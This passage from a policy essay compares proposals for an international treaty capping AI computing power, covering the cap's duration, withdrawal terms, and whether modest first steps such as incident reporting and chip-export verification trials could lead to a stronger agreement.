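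The objection is correct for the end of 2026, but it does not rule out a cap permanently. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt every other navy, yet it accepted parity with Britain and scrapped ships, partly because Congress did not want to pay for the race. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace of AI development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A serious accident could make governments want a slower pace too, but they would then have to negotiate in a hurry with inspection methods that are mostly unfinished.

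### How long a cap should last and how to leave it

A government that is unsure about the danger will want to know how the limits would end. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no end date, but the Council could lift the limits once researchers had solved the main safety problems, which might take decades.

Finke instead recommends a term of five years. A new body would spend that time working out the conditions under which countries could safely raise the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would then have to accept them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

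He gives good reasons for not fixing the conditions in advance. Companies that want the limits lifted would try to satisfy the wording of a condition, regardless of its purpose. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A panel of experts might judge the risks better, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

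A fixed term should also make the agreement easier to negotiate, since Fearon's argument implies that states bargain less hard over terms that bind them for only five years. But everyone knows when the limits may end, and developers can prepare by buying chips and building data centres, as Finke acknowledges. His rule for deadlock makes this worse because an extension needs agreement, so a state that expects to win a race can reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire.

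The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests, for example if a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a leading data centre so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when such a country started building could be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished.

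Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and in that time to hand over its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superhuman AI. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. A withdrawal clause normally reassures a government that it can escape a bad bargain, but a state that withdrew under this one would be worse off than if it had never joined.

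Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, and he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is weak support, because Japan hid violations and then ended the treaty on the earliest date its terms allowed. Major powers have usually insisted on the right to withdraw from arms treaties, so they are more likely to accept a withdrawal clause like his than to surrender their chips. But four months is very little time for the remaining members to adjust, especially if the state that leaves has kept its data centres intact.

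### Whether weak agreements lead to strong ones

Scher and colleagues expect that states would adopt their treaty only in stages, and sketch a path that starts with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The United States and China would then confidentially tell each other every year about their most dangerous systems and the locations of their data centres, and give notice of large training runs. They would wait until after that to negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.

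Critics of voluntary bodies fear that governments will stop at the beginning of such a path. The theory of institutional choice partly supports this fear, since states tend to keep any arrangement whose results they can tolerate. A leader under pressure to act on AI can point to an existing dialogue. But the ozone treaties began just as modestly. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and Belfield notes that its model agreement on inspections came about thirteen years after the agency's founding.

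A weak agreement is more useful if it leaves something that a later treaty could build on. If the United States and China agree on what counts as a serious incident and report several honestly, they will have a shared definition, officials who know one another, and some evidence about whether the other side keeps its word. Another summit declaration would add almost none of this. But even a useful first step may take too long. If efficiency triples every year, a cap based on today's computing would be meaningless after the thirteen years that the IAEA needed.

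Governments can shorten the delay by developing verification before they agree on what to verify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips would let governments test methods that a broader agreement could use later. Inspections and guided video tours of data centres are already fairly well established, while audits of the computing power that cloud companies rent out are new. The United States has reasons to pay for this work even if no treaty follows. China will be slower to trust methods that American officials designed to keep chips away from it, so joint trials at a few civilian data centres in both countries would be better preparation for a cap.
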